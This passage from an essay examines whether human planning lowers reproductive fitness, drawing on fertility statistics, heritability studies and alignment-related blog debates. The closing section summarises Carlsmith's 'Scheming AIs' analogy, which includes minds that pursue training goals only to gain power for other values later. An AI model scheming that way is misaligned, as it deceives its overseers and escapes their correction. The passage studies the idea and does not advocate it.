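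Finland shows how much that choice can distort the figures. PsyPost's *Declining church membership is driving down birth rates in Finland* reports that members of the state church have more children than Finns with no religious affiliation, even after adjusting for income, education, employment and place of residence, and that the gap has widened. This doesn't establish that leaving the church lowers fertility, because the gap could widen without any change in family size if the people who leave already have fewer children. For example, if 100 members average 1.8 children and the 20 who leave average 1.2, the average for the remaining 80 rises to 1.95.

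Brainerd and Malkova found a setting that largely avoids this problem. In 1982 the Soviet Union expanded maternity benefits in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Most mothers received a quarter of the average woman's wage until the child was one, a cash payment at birth, and the right to return to their jobs within 18 months. They compared women there with women in five other East European countries where benefits did not change much. Over the next three years, the chance of having another child rose by 24% among Baltic women aged 18 to 33, but did not rise among women who were ineligible.

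They then divided the women by whether religion had been important in their childhood homes. The whole increase came from women who said it had been. These women had not chosen a religious upbringing, and they had grown up under a state that closed churches and banned religious teaching for children. Before the reform, they had married at about the same age as other Baltic women, spent about as long in education and had about as many children. After the reform, first births came earlier, but completed fertility also rose.

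This evidence comes from one reform in a planned economy and from women's recollections of their childhoods decades later. Still, it helps to explain why similar payments produce different results. A benefit makes it easier for people who already partly want a child to have one. It makes little difference to the decisions of people who don't want another or would have had one anyway. The Quebec families who responded most to the bonus were deciding whether to have a third child, and most of the Georgians who heard the patriarch's offer thought the ideal family had three or more.

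Any government that plans for more births therefore depends on parents' own plans. Officials can set a target and estimate its cost, but parents decide for their own reasons and may take the money for a child they were going to have anyway. Romania's rulers tried to raise births without parents' consent. They got some of the births they wanted, but millions of women found their own ways to avoid the rest, and thousands died in the attempt.

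## Does planning lead away from fitness by default, or serve whatever the planner wants?

The Romanian women who found ways around the abortion ban planned at least as hard to avoid having a child as a couple at a fertility clinic plans to have one. On the amplifier view, they and the couple used the same ability to pursue different goals. On the default-divergence view, the Romanian women are the ordinary case, and the couple is an exception because they happen to want a child.

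### The argument for divergence

The default-divergence view rests on four premises:

1. Human drives are directed at proxies for fitness, such as sex, food and company, and not at fitness itself.
2. Planning gives people options that none of their ancestors had, so selection never had a chance to weed out the people who would take them.
3. Some of these options satisfy a drive more cheaply than the old ways did, and leave no children.
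4. A better planner finds such options more often and takes them.

If all four are true, more planning leads to fewer descendants. Katja Grace presents this argument in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* before disputing it. People avoid having children, the argument goes, because children get in the way of satisfying other urges.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is clearly true of sex, because contraception lets people keep the pleasure without some twenty years of expense raising a child. But it isn't true of every drive, and the fourth premise takes more to establish than it seems to.

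Suppose that the traditional way to get affection is to marry and have children, but that only one in ten of all the possible ways involves children. A person who follows tradition is certain to have children. Someone who compares ten randomly chosen options and picks the easiest has children 10% of the time, provided that how easy an option is has nothing to do with whether it involves children. The chance is still 10% if they compare a thousand options. Switching from tradition to planning therefore lowers the chance of having children, but comparing more options lowers it further only if the options without children also tend to be easier.

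Options without a child are often less demanding when the aim is sex, company or an interesting life, but none of them will do when the aim is to raise a child. The argument that planning leads away from fitness by default is therefore only as strong as the claim that people mostly want things other than raising children.

### How well people still pursue the old aims

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight tried to put rough numbers on this question by splitting it in two: how well people's everyday aims, or subgoals, add up to reproductive fitness, and how faithfully modern people still pursue those aims.

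For the second question, the essay considers only lasting aims that were closely tied to reproduction in the past, and takes seven of them from a 2010 psychological model. Being good at watching short videos on a phone, for example, should not count as a success for natural selection. A score of 10 means people pursue the aim as strongly as their ancestors did.

| Subgoal | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
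| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 | People avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People avoid violence and accidents, but handle uncertain risks poorly |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends but don't, partly because of substitutes such as television |
| Status | 10 | Interest seems as strong as ever |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology offers substitutes, and other activities compete |
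| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the distant past is hard to compare |
| Parenting | 7 | Birth rates are falling, but people freeze eggs, endure fertility treatment and adopt at great cost |

The scores average 8.2. dynomight admits making them up, but thinks any sensible scorer would find that people still pursue these aims fairly well.

That is probably right, but the average is a poor measure of fitness. Someone who scored 10 on the first six aims and 0 on parenting would average 8.6 and might leave no descendants. The parenting score doesn't measure fitness either, because adopting a stranger's child counts toward it.

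dynomight draws two conclusions that pull against each other. One is that the subgoals no longer add up to fitness, as the neglected option of donating sperm or eggs shows. The other is that selection did remarkably well, because people could have invented birth control and then stopped having babies altogether. Instead they go on having them, very deliberately, and some even choose among embryos.

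The essay also attributes much of the failure to intelligence, on the grounds that people who can think and plan are much better at satisfying the subgoals without reproducing. Contraception supports this, but sperm donation doesn't, because a man who couldn't plan at all wouldn't donate sperm either. Suppose a man's great-grandfather had six children and could have had ten, while the man himself has two and could have a hundred by donating. The gap between actual and possible children has grown by 94, from 4 to 98. Only 4 of that increase comes from having fewer children. The other 90 comes from an opportunity that other people's planning created and that he doesn't want.

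Proxies can also fail without any planning by the animal. One reader of the essay mentions birds that neglect their own eggs to sit on enormous fake ones. The reader thinks people resist this kind of trap surprisingly well with children. Most people would happily eat a calorie-free sweet that tasted the same, and they accept sex without pregnancy. But they would find it horrifying to raise an artificial child, or to take a pill that produced the feelings of parenthood without a child.

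The reader suggests that selection gave people a general aversion to fakes in the areas that matter most. That is a guess, and the low score for friendship counts against it, because many people do use television as a substitute for company. A simpler explanation is that parents want the child and not the feeling, so a pill doesn't give them what they want. Either way, the third premise fails for the drive that most directly produces descendants.

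### The wish for children is older than contraception

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, makes the best-known case that people still want what selection shaped them to want. He objects to accounts of contraception that assume people evolved to want only sex. Newborns need years of care, so parents who wanted only sex would have left few surviving children. He therefore distinguishes the desire for sex from the desire to have children and the desire to look after and protect them. Contraception interferes only with the way the desire for sex used to lead to having children.

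People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Sotala quotes an anthropology textbook on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, who killed about a fifth of their children. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry their children and feed them well into their teens, have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work from an early age. Sotala infers that people have always weighed children against other things and still do so in much the same way.

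A commenter objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already spent energy on the pregnancy and risked her life. Sotala agreed that the two weren't equivalent. The objection shows that contraception let people keep their families small with much less energy and risk, but not that the wish for small families is new.

Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people had children or wanted them. He thinks falling birth rates may not last, and he gives more weight to the fact that most individuals want children and explicitly plan to have them.

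The 78% figure counters the claim that people have lost interest in reproduction. It doesn't show that they are having as many children as before, because it includes both couples who want one child and couples who want six.

### Old drives and sudden changes in behaviour

The longest exchange under Sotala's post was about how much behaviour can change while drives stay the same. Sotala accepted that a drive that once led to more descendants can persist after it stops doing so. But he rejected the stronger claim that people now behave in ways completely unconnected to what selection favoured.

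The commenter who pressed him agreed with most of his facts about evolution, including that people still have the drives they evolved with, but thought the modest claim was enough to cause trouble. Drives differ in how much they specify. The drives to breathe and blink more or less fix the behaviour, leaving little room for choice. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify almost nothing about what to do, so people have to work that out by reasoning, and their answer can change completely when the facts change.

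The commenter's example was the eradication of disease. For most of history nobody could attempt it. Then, within a very short time by evolutionary standards, people built microscopes, manufactured vaccines, set up international organizations and eradicated smallpox. The drives behind the campaign were ancient, although an observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to abolish diseases.

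Sotala replied that our ancestors would easily have understood the motive. He thought people in any period would have cheered a story about magicians abolishing a plague, even if they wondered why the magicians bothered to cure other tribes. If so, he didn't see why the new behaviour should count as a break with the old values.

Sotala and the commenter are both right about the smallpox campaign, but they are answering different questions. Sotala asks whether people still have the same values, while the commenter asks whether anyone could have predicted what people would do. Neither answer establishes how the new behaviour affects fitness, which depends on how many descendants it leaves.

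The wish for a child is an abstract drive, more like curiosity than like blinking, and it leaves so much to reasoning that it too can produce sudden changes in behaviour. IVF was one such change, and it served a wish that Sotala's foragers would have recognized. Contraception changed behaviour just as abruptly, and the wish to have sex without another baby to feed is equally old. Abstract drives therefore explain why planning can change behaviour so quickly, but they give no reason to expect the changes to move consistently toward or away from fitness.

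### A simple model

A small model can show how a capacity with no direction of its own could still lower the number of births. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *N* be the number of children a person would have without any deliberate control, *D* the number the person wants, and *c* the degree of control, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. Then

$$\text{children} = (1-c)\,N + c\,D$$

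With no control, the person has *N* children. Planning therefore changes the number by

$$c\,D - c\,N = c\,(D-N)$$

Whether planning raises or lowers the number of children a person has depends only on whether they want more than they would have without it. Suppose a tenth of people can't conceive without help and the rest would have seven children each without birth control. If everyone wants two children and planning lets them have two, it raises the first group from zero to two and lowers the rest from seven to two.

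| Group | *N* | *D* | *c* | Children with planning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertile (10%) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| Fertile (90%) | 7 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | −4.5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 2 | 0.86 | 2.35 | −3.95 |

In the model, planning lets infertile people have children, but the average number of children still falls by almost two-thirds because most people can easily have more than they want. Everyone wants as many children as before and ends up closer to that number.

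This result fits the amplifier view because the same ability raises births for one group and lowers them for the other. It also fits the default-divergence view's prediction, because planning lowers births in the population as a whole. However, the default-divergence view attributes this drop to people finding substitutes for children, while the model only requires that people want fewer than seven children.

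The model leaves out child survival, which could greatly change the size of the effect. Suppose only four of the seven children reached adulthood, while all the children in smaller families did because their parents could feed them better. Planning would then reduce a fertile person's number of surviving children by 1.5 instead of 4.5. To make up the difference, each child in the smaller family would need to have 60% more children than each surviving child in the large one (4 / 2.5 = 1.6). Where hunger and disease kill many children, extra food and care might close part of this gap by making children healthier. In rich countries, where almost every child survives, small families are much harder to defend as a way of having more descendants.

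The model also counts births, although selection acts on each group's share of the next generation. Planning raises infertile people's share from zero to about 4% (0.1 / 2.35), so counting one extra child each understates their gain in fitness. Fertile people's share falls only from 100% to 96%, even though each has 4.5 fewer children, because other fertile people have cut back too.

Finally, the model treats *N*, *D* and *c* as separate and fixed. But using contraception at 25 can reduce how many children a person is able to have at 40, and people change their minds about how many they want.

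### Births that people didn't plan

If people have more children than they want because they have imperfect control over their fertility, better control should mainly prevent unplanned births. According to *Armed Conflict and Unwanted Births in Colombia*, about 121 million pregnancies a year worldwide were unintended between 2015 and 2019, and 39% of them ended in a birth. That is about 47 million births a year.

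In the United States, births fell during the recession that began in late 2007 and, unexpectedly, kept falling after the economy recovered. In *The Great Recession's Baby-less Recovery*, Buckles, Guldi and Schmidt (2025) asked how much of the decline was in births that mothers hadn't intended. Birth certificates don't record intention, so the economists used a national survey of women. They classed a birth as unintended if the mother had leaned towards avoiding the pregnancy or if the baby came at least two years earlier than she wanted. They estimated how strongly a mother's age, marital status, race, number of earlier children and place of residence predicted an unintended birth, then applied those relationships to the records of nearly every birth in the country.

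The number of births fell by 13.1% between 2007 and 2019. Intended births fell by 8.5% and unintended births by 22%, so unintended births accounted for 57% of the decline. Their share of all births fell from about 34% in 2008 to 30% in 2019.

These figures are predictions from mothers' characteristics, and the exact share depends on the method. The first version of the research, *Fertility Trends in the United States, 1980-2017* (2019), attributed 35% of the decline up to 2016 to a fall in unintended births, while the later version attributes 64% of the decline over the same years to it. The finding that unintended births fell faster than births overall is more secure, because it held in all sixty versions of the calculation that Buckles and colleagues tried for 2007 to 2016.

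So far this looks like the model with a rising *c*. The number of further children women wanted stayed flat overall and rose among those most likely to have an unintended birth. More of these women were using implants and intrauterine devices, which rarely fail. Abortion can't explain the decline, because abortions in this group fell by nearly half.

But better contraception explains a fairly small part of the fall in unintended births. Among the women at highest risk, Buckles and colleagues attribute about 5% of the fall between the 2006–10 and 2017–19 surveys to more effective methods. They attribute 21% to changes in who the women were and 71% to less sex, assuming that births fall in proportion to how often people have sex. If the comparison ends with the 2015–17 survey instead, contraception explains 21% and less sex 36%.

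Having less sex lowers *N*, but it raises *c* only if people abstain to avoid pregnancy. The researchers don't settle on a cause, but they mention smartphones and changes in dating as possibilities. A woman who spends her evenings on her phone may have fewer children as a result. This would still be a divergence from fitness, and perhaps a good example of an easy substitute for a partner, but her planning would have little to do with it.

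The decline in unintended births was also disproportionately a decline in births that came too soon, to women who wanted a child eventually. So far, these women have not simply had their babies later, which would have left their number of children unchanged. Women who were in their early twenties around 2008 had reached their early thirties by 2018, and the birth rate at that age was falling too. Some of them may still catch up.

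### Children people wanted and didn't have

In the model, every fertile person who wants two children has at least two, but real people who want two often have fewer. In the United States and each of 19 European countries, women born in the early 1970s ended up with fewer children on average than women of their generation had said they intended to have when they were 20 to 24, and more remained childless than had intended to.

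Earlier generations had similar gaps between intended and actual family size. At age 24, American women born between 1957 and 1964 intended to have 2.22 children on average, and they went on to have 1.97. Norwegian women born in the mid-1950s intended to have 2.4 and had about 2.1. In more recent European surveys, women in their forties have 0.4 to 0.6 fewer children than they consider ideal, depending on the country.

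The difference of 0.25 among the Americans is a net figure, because some women had more children than they wanted. If unwanted births raised the average by 0.2 children per woman, for instance, then wanted births that never happened must have lowered it by about 0.45.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that complete control over family size would have raised American births. If every woman had had the number of children she wanted at age 24, the average would have been 2.22, an increase of 13%. That increase is almost six times the net 0.043 children per woman that fertility treatment added in the Dutch simulation.

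People fall short of the number of children they want partly because modern contraception makes it easy not to have a baby this year, but no treatment makes it easy to have one at 40. At 24, a woman who wants two children could still go on to have many more, and planning lets her wait. By 38, she might expect 0.8 children without help, and a clinic might give her a *c* of 0.3. She can then expect 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.16 children instead of two, even though her planning worked well at every stage.

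The tools for postponing births work much better than the tools for catching up later, so even people who use both competently will tend to have fewer children than they want. This asymmetry is the best evidence that planning tends to lead away from fitness by default under present conditions. It doesn't depend on people losing interest in children or being tempted by substitutes.

In most of the countries where researchers have compared levels of education, the gap between how many children women intend to have and how many they have is largest among the highly educated. These women don't consistently intend to have fewer children than others, and they are presumably at least as good at planning. But they are also planning for a degree, a profession and a home, and those plans usually come first. Planning helps people pursue all of their aims, and when two aims compete for the same ten years,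 people postpone the one that seems able to wait.

Circumstances can also keep people who give priority to children from having them when they planned to. Spéder and Bálint (2025), in *Heterogeneity in realization of short-term fertility intentions across Europe*, found that people were more likely to have the child they were planning where jobs were stable, inflation was low and the welfare state provided more support. A couple may still want a child but wait because one of them might lose a job.

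Having fewer children than planned isn't always a disappointment, though. A woman of 22 who says she wants two children may not yet have a partner or any idea what she will be doing at 35, and may just be describing a typical family. If she later decides one is enough, she has changed her plan rather than failed to carry it out.

In *Multiple dimensions of uncertainty in fertility goals* (2025), Badolato, Hayford and Guzzo distinguish how sure people are about the number of children they want, how strongly they want them, and whether they expect to have them. Two women who both say they want two children can therefore respond very differently to a job offer abroad. In *Trends and Levels in Men’s and Women’s Fertility Goals* (2026), Badolato and Hayford say it is still unclear how much changing wishes have contributed to recent declines in birth rates, though some research finds that wishes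 have been largely stable and that people are postponing children or not having the ones they want.

### Does reasoning change the number people want?

If planning changed only *c*, the amplifier view would be almost entirely right. But reasoning about consequences may also change *D*. If it usually lowers *D*, the default-divergence view would be right, for a reason the simple model leaves out.

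There is good evidence that the number of children people want responds to what children cost and contribute. A farmer may want seven children because they can herd goats at age six and support him when he is old. Once he has a tractor and a pension, he can want three without caring less about children. Sotala's general account of such changes is that people have deep values that stay fairly constant, and that they learn strategies for satisfying those values and come to experience the strategies as part of who they are. A warrior from a tribal society would despise office work because he learned that killing enemies was the way to earn respect. If he discovered that he could earn love, respect and power without killing, he might come to think our society wasn't so bad.

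For family size, this means planning will lower *D* wherever people wanted children as a means to something else and now have a better one. The third premise of the default-divergence view holds here, because a pension is a real substitute for a son's support in old age. It doesn't hold for the part of the wish that is for having and raising a child.

The wish to have children seems fairly robust. Among European women aged 18 to 29, the average number of children intended ranges from 1.8 in Finland to 2.5 in Moldova. These women have pensions, contraception and plenty of other things to do, yet they still intend to have about two children on average. Researchers have found no consistent difference between the number of children the most educated young women want and the number others want, which suggests that study and reflection don't steadily weaken the wish. This isn't decisive, because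 a person can spend many years in education without reflecting on whether to have children.

Ideas can raise or lower the number of children people want. Religious women in Europe intend to have more children early in life, and a woman who adopts Quiverfull beliefs at 25 may go from wanting two to wanting as many as God sends. Someone who decides that the planet has too many people may go from wanting two to wanting none. dynomight expects to have wanted children more in a subculture that treated them as the central purpose of life, and less in one that considered babies gauche. dynomight's essay credits this kind of cultural influence with much of the success people still have at reproducing. People use reasoning in all of these changes, but they get their premises from the people around them, and more careful reasoning won't necessarily lead to a smaller family.

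Learning that selection installed the wish for children because it spread genes need not weaken the wish, just as learning why sugar tastes sweet doesn't make cake less enjoyable. Someone who doesn't care about spreading genes could still conclude that there is no reason to act on the wish. But dynomight wrote an essay that made human aims look accidental and a bit grubby, and reported that understanding them reduced the wish to pursue them by "essentially zero".

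Knowing why a drive evolved doesn't seem to create a wish for fitness. Soares knew why people evolved to enjoy art when he refused to trade that enjoyment for fitness. These reports come from two people who write about evolution for pleasure and may not be typical, but the reports suggest that learning why a drive evolved has little effect on it in either direction. People deciding whether to have children usually think about their partner, work, money and the life the child would have, which can lead to a larger or smaller family.

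### Three meanings of "by default"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "by default", which people use in at least three ways.

"By default" may mean that planning for an arbitrary drive leads away from fitness. If we picked an aim at random, such as collecting stamps or smoking as much as possible, an agent who planned well for it would rarely leave more descendants than one who planned badly. Very few ways of getting a large stamp collection involve having children, and time spent on stamps leaves less for everything else. This is true of arbitrary drives, and the Efe smokers are an example, but it doesn't automatically carry over to people in general, because selection didn't pick human drives at random. It favoured those that led to surviving children in the past, including a wish to have children and an urge to look after them.

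It may instead mean that planning has, on average, led people away from fitness. Births per woman over the last two centuries support this, since people who could have had many children have used their growing control to have few. The claim looks much weaker over a longer period, because the ability to plan presumably spread by helping planners find more food, avoid more dangers and raise more children than their rivals. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human intelligence was an enormous success when measured by fitness. Grace goes further and suggests that selection really favours continued existence, and that humanity may turn out to be astonishingly good at it.

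One reply to Grace is that selection favours individuals who increase their share of the group even if they are driving the whole group to extinction. This is a sound objection to measuring fitness by the size of the human population, but it also weakens the argument that falling birth rates show planning leading away from fitness, since birth rates can fall without changing anybody's share. Showing that planning lowers fitness in the strict sense would require evidence that people who plan more leave fewer descendants than people around them who plan less. Highly educated women do have fewer children than other women in many countries, but education is an uncertain guide to how much people plan, and the comparison reverses for infertile couples, who may need to plan to have children at all.

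The third meaning concerns the effect of a little more planning now, for people as they are. In the model, a little more control changes a person's number of children in proportion to *D* − *N*, where *N* here means the number the person would go on to have without the added control. For a fertile 20-year-old with unreliable contraception, *N* is well above *D*, so better planning means fewer births, or at least later ones. For a couple aged 36 who have been trying for a year and want two children, *N* may be below 1, so better planning means more births.

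As people start families later, more of them resemble the couple and fewer resemble the 20-year-old. In a country where most unintended births have already disappeared and women have fewer children than they want, giving people more control over family size could raise births, depending on the form it takes. A cheaper contraceptive implant would still lower births. A treatment that let women conceive as easily at 42 as at 30 might raise them, unless people responded by waiting until 45.

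Someone who thinks planning leads away from fitness by default can answer that planning has barely started, and that people may yet invent things they much prefer to children. Two hundred years ago nobody could have predicted that television or the contraceptive pill would compete with family life. We can't rule out more such inventions, and they already seem to have replaced some friendship. So far, though, people have mostly used substitutes to avoid having a third or a seventh child. Many people who have been unable to have a first child still choose another cycle of IVF over every available substitute.

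## Will people who plan to have children become more common?

Even if people invent things that most of them prefer to children, some will still want children, and they will be the parents of most of the next generation. If their children tend to share that wish, it should become more common. How quickly this happens depends on how closely people's family sizes resemble their parents', and on whether anything else changes family size faster.

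### From sexual desire to the wish for children

Selection can act on a trait only when differences in that trait affect the number of surviving children. Contraception has weakened the link between sex and births, so selection should now act less on sexual desire and more on the wish for children.

Some genetic evidence fits this. *Life without sex*, a study of adults who have never had sex, notes that the genetic influences on having many sexual partners don't tend to be associated with having many children. The number of partners is a rough guide to sexual desire, because a faithful couple may have a lot of sex. But the genetic influences on never having sex are associated with having fewer children, so sexual interest still matters for how many children people have.

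Other traits lead to births too, such as conceiving easily or having a first child young. A commenter on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* suggests that men who tend to forget condoms are also becoming more common. Implants and intrauterine devices weaken that effect because nobody has to remember to use them. As contraception becomes more reliable, births depend more on somebody wanting a child.

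When a trait strongly affects fitness, the more successful genetic variants spread until everyone has them, which leaves few genetic differences. Biologists therefore had good reason to doubt that genes could explain much of the variation in family size. But differences that had little effect on family size in one environment can have a larger effect in another. Two women who differed slightly in how much they liked babies might both have had seven children in 1800, while today one might have three and the other none. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, trace this idea to a 1996 article by Udry, who argued that genes should influence family size more when social rules leave people freer to choose.

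Historical records partly support Udry. Among Danish twins, genes explained almost none of the variation in women's family size before birth rates fell, and 40% to 50% of it during the fall. Genetic influence then dropped and rose again in later generations. In the Dutch province of Zeeland, researchers compared 100,000 pairs of siblings born between 1810 and 1870. Genetic influence there rose as birth rates began to fall, especially among women in towns and in places with a liberal religious climate.

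### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a simple formula for how much a trait changes in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

*R* is the response, the change in a trait's average. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences between people. *S* is the selection differential, the gap between the average for a whole generation and the average for those in it who become parents, counting each parent once per child.

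Take five women who have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 children. They average 1.8. But of their nine children, one comes from a family of one, two from a family of two and six from families of three, so the average child comes from a family of 23/9, or 2.56. The selection differential is 2.56 − 1.8 = 0.76. When the trait is family size itself, the differential always equals the variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by the mean:

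$$S = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

In the UK Biobank, a large British health study, participants had 1.8 children on average with a standard deviation of 1.2, according to *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*. That gives a differential (variance divided by mean) of 1.44/1.8 = 0.8. With a heritability of 0.1, the next generation would average 0.08 more children if nothing else changed. The table adds two samples of women from *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015).

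| Sample | Mean | Standard deviation | Differential | Gain per generation, heritability 0.1 | Gain per generation, heritability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| British women (TwinsUK) | 2.07 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Dutch women (LifeLines) | 2.25 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

If fertility rose by 0.08 children per woman each generation, a country would take more than a century to get from 1.8 to the replacement level of about 2.1, but if it rose by 0.24, the country would take less than forty years.

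The calculation assumes that children from large families go on to have as many children as other people do, which seems to be roughly true. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found that having few children raised the social position of later generations but reduced the number of descendants in the long run.

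### How strongly family size runs in families

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Among Danes born between 1953 and 1959, the correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins. The researchers estimated heritability at about 0.3 and found no clear effect of growing up in the same home. In a Swedish study of twins born between 1915 and 1929, the heritability estimate was 0.24.

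Tropf and colleagues avoided relatives altogether. They took 6,758 British and Dutch women who were not closely related, measured how similar each pair was across about a million points in the genome, and tested whether genetically similar women had similar numbers of children. They estimated heritability at 0.10, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between almost 0 and 0.2. This method misses rare variants, so it may give too low a figure, while family studies may give too high a figure because relatives also share circumstances. (The researchers left out 60 women who had used IVF, because treatment can hide inherited infertility.)

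Studies of parents and children measure everything passed down in a family, whether through genes or upbringing. In French data on 182,000 people born between 1932 and 1966, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that people's number of siblings correlates with their number of children at about 0.17 for women and 0.13 for men. If each extra child in the parents' family goes with roughly 0.15 more children in the next generation, the UK Biobank differential gives a gain of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 per generation. That is closer to the genomic estimate than to the twin estimate, and it doesn't depend on how much of the resemblance is genetic.

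Family size can be heritable even if the wish for children is not. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a search through the genomes of 785,604 Europeans that found 43 regions linked to having more children or to having none. Many of these regions are also linked to the age of puberty or menopause, sex hormones or endometriosis, a disease that can make conceiving difficult. In the UK Biobank, genetic variants associated with more education are also associated with fewer children and later first births. Selection may therefore partly favour people who leave education early and start families young, even if they want no more children than anyone else.

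Studies that ask people about their wish for children provide better evidence of it. Danish researchers asked twins how old they were when they first tried to have a child, and estimated the heritability of that age at 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men. An American study found that genes influence how many children people want, and through that how many they have. But in the Danish study, only about 10% of the genetic variation in family size overlapped with the genetic variation in the age at which people first tried. Selection on family size probably strengthens the wish for children, but more slowly than the totals in the table suggest, because some of the response is in other traits.

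### Models that predict a recovery

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled people who inherit a preference for large or small families from their parents but copy their way of life from others. At first nobody has a small family to copy, even though 80% of the population would prefer one, according to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. Once someone introduces a way of life with few children, it spreads quickly and births fall. The minority who prefer large families even after seeing the alternative then have most of the children, and births recover.

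In a second version, people keep inventing new ways of life that go with small families. Each one attracts some people who had resisted the previous one, so fertility can stay low indefinitely.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added the breeder's equation to the United Nations' population model. The UN assumed that fertility in countries that had completed the move to small families would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with a heritability of 0.3. This raised the median forecast for world fertility in 2095–2100 from the UN's 1.82 children per woman to 2.21, and the forecast for world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. For Europe, the fertility forecast rose from 1.83 to 2.46.

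The European figure is easy to check because their model is simple. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the selection differential is always 1. Fertility then rises by 0.3 per 30-year generation, or 0.05 every five years. After seventeen five-year steps, a country at 1.6 in 2010–15 would reach 2.45 by the end of the century. Real family sizes vary less than a Poisson distribution implies. With the UK Biobank's differential of 0.8 and the genomic heritability of 0.1, the same country would gain only about 0.23 and reach 1.83.

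### Culture can change faster

The strongest evidence against a quick recovery is the rising age at which women have their first child. The average has risen by four or five years across Europe and the United States since the 1970s, even though selection should be lowering it. Tropf and colleagues found that genes for an earlier first birth tend to go with having more children (a genetic correlation of −0.62 between age at first birth and number of children). They call the delay an "evolutionary override" by the environment.

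Birth rates can also fall much faster than selection can raise them. Norway's fell by more than half a child per woman between 2009 and 2024. If selection raised the rate by 0.08 children per woman each generation, reversing that fall would take about seven generations.

Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a then-recent rise in births in developed countries was the start of a broad recovery to above-replacement levels. Births have since fallen in countries such as Norway, which counts against the timing of their forecast but not against the mechanism behind it.

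Collins and Page accept that new ways of life could delay a recovery, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. But they argue that people in rich countries already have reliable contraception, careers for women and very low child mortality. Families that are still large have stayed large anyway, so a further fall would need a new kind of influence. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some resistance to old influences, but not to new ones. Smartphones are already a new influence of this kind if they are behind the recent decline in how often Americans have sex.

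A change in environment can also reverse which traits lead to large families. Collins and Page note that richer people tended to have more children before birth rates fell, while richer women, at least, now tend to have fewer. A gene that helped its carriers get rich would have spread before the change and might now become less common.

### When children don't take after their parents

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, argue that a high-fertility group need not rescue a shrinking population, even if most of its children follow their parents. (Two of them, Spears and Geruso, later wrote *After the Spike*.) Count only women, and let *F* be the number of daughters per woman in the group and *p* the share of daughters who grow up to live as their mothers did. If nobody joins from outside, the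 group shrinks when

$$p \times F < 1$$

The Amish pass this test easily because their families are large and most of their children stay. But a group whose women average 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom follow their mothers, has only 0.96 successors per woman.

People who want larger families can become the majority without bringing back population growth, even when others join them. In a worked example, Arenberg and colleagues add a low-fertility group whose women average 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility group. In the long run, about three-quarters of women belong to the high-fertility group, but the whole population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

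People who plan to have children may become more common without ever becoming a majority. Suppose 10% of people organize their lives around having children and have three each, while everyone else has 1.5. If all the children of the first group do the same as their parents, the group will be a majority in four generations. If a third of them live like everyone else instead, and nobody joins from outside, the group's share will never rise above a third, because the children who leave keep adding to the rest of the population.

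High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries. In India, it fell in all 16 groups they compared, which were divided by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in a town. Religious American women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, roughly the same fall as among non-religious women. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

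Arenberg and colleagues also point out that in Collins and Page's model, fertility rises continuously once a country has completed the move to small families, which hasn't happened in developed countries. In their own model, growth depends on how many children people have and how many of those children follow their parents' example. Both can change, so the model doesn't predict decline either. Selection probably gives people who want children a growing share of the population relative to others living under the same conditions, but those conditions could still lower everyone's births faster than selection raises them.

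### What kind of mind selection would favour

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines that human technology stays at its present level while selection works on people for a vastly longer time. He offers this as a loose analogy for how training might shape the goals of an AI system that understands its training. He asks which of these would come to dominate:

- people who value the spread of their genes for its own sake
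- people who value something that goes closely with it, such as having as many children as possible, without aiming at fitness
- people with other long-term aims who pursue fitness as a way to gain power for their values later.

Carlsmith makes no firm prediction. He thinks present-day people most resemble those who value something that correlates with fitness, though much of what they value, such as pleasure and status, correlates with it rather poorly. He also warns that selection acts on values only indirectly, through genomes that build brains, which then learn values partly from other people.

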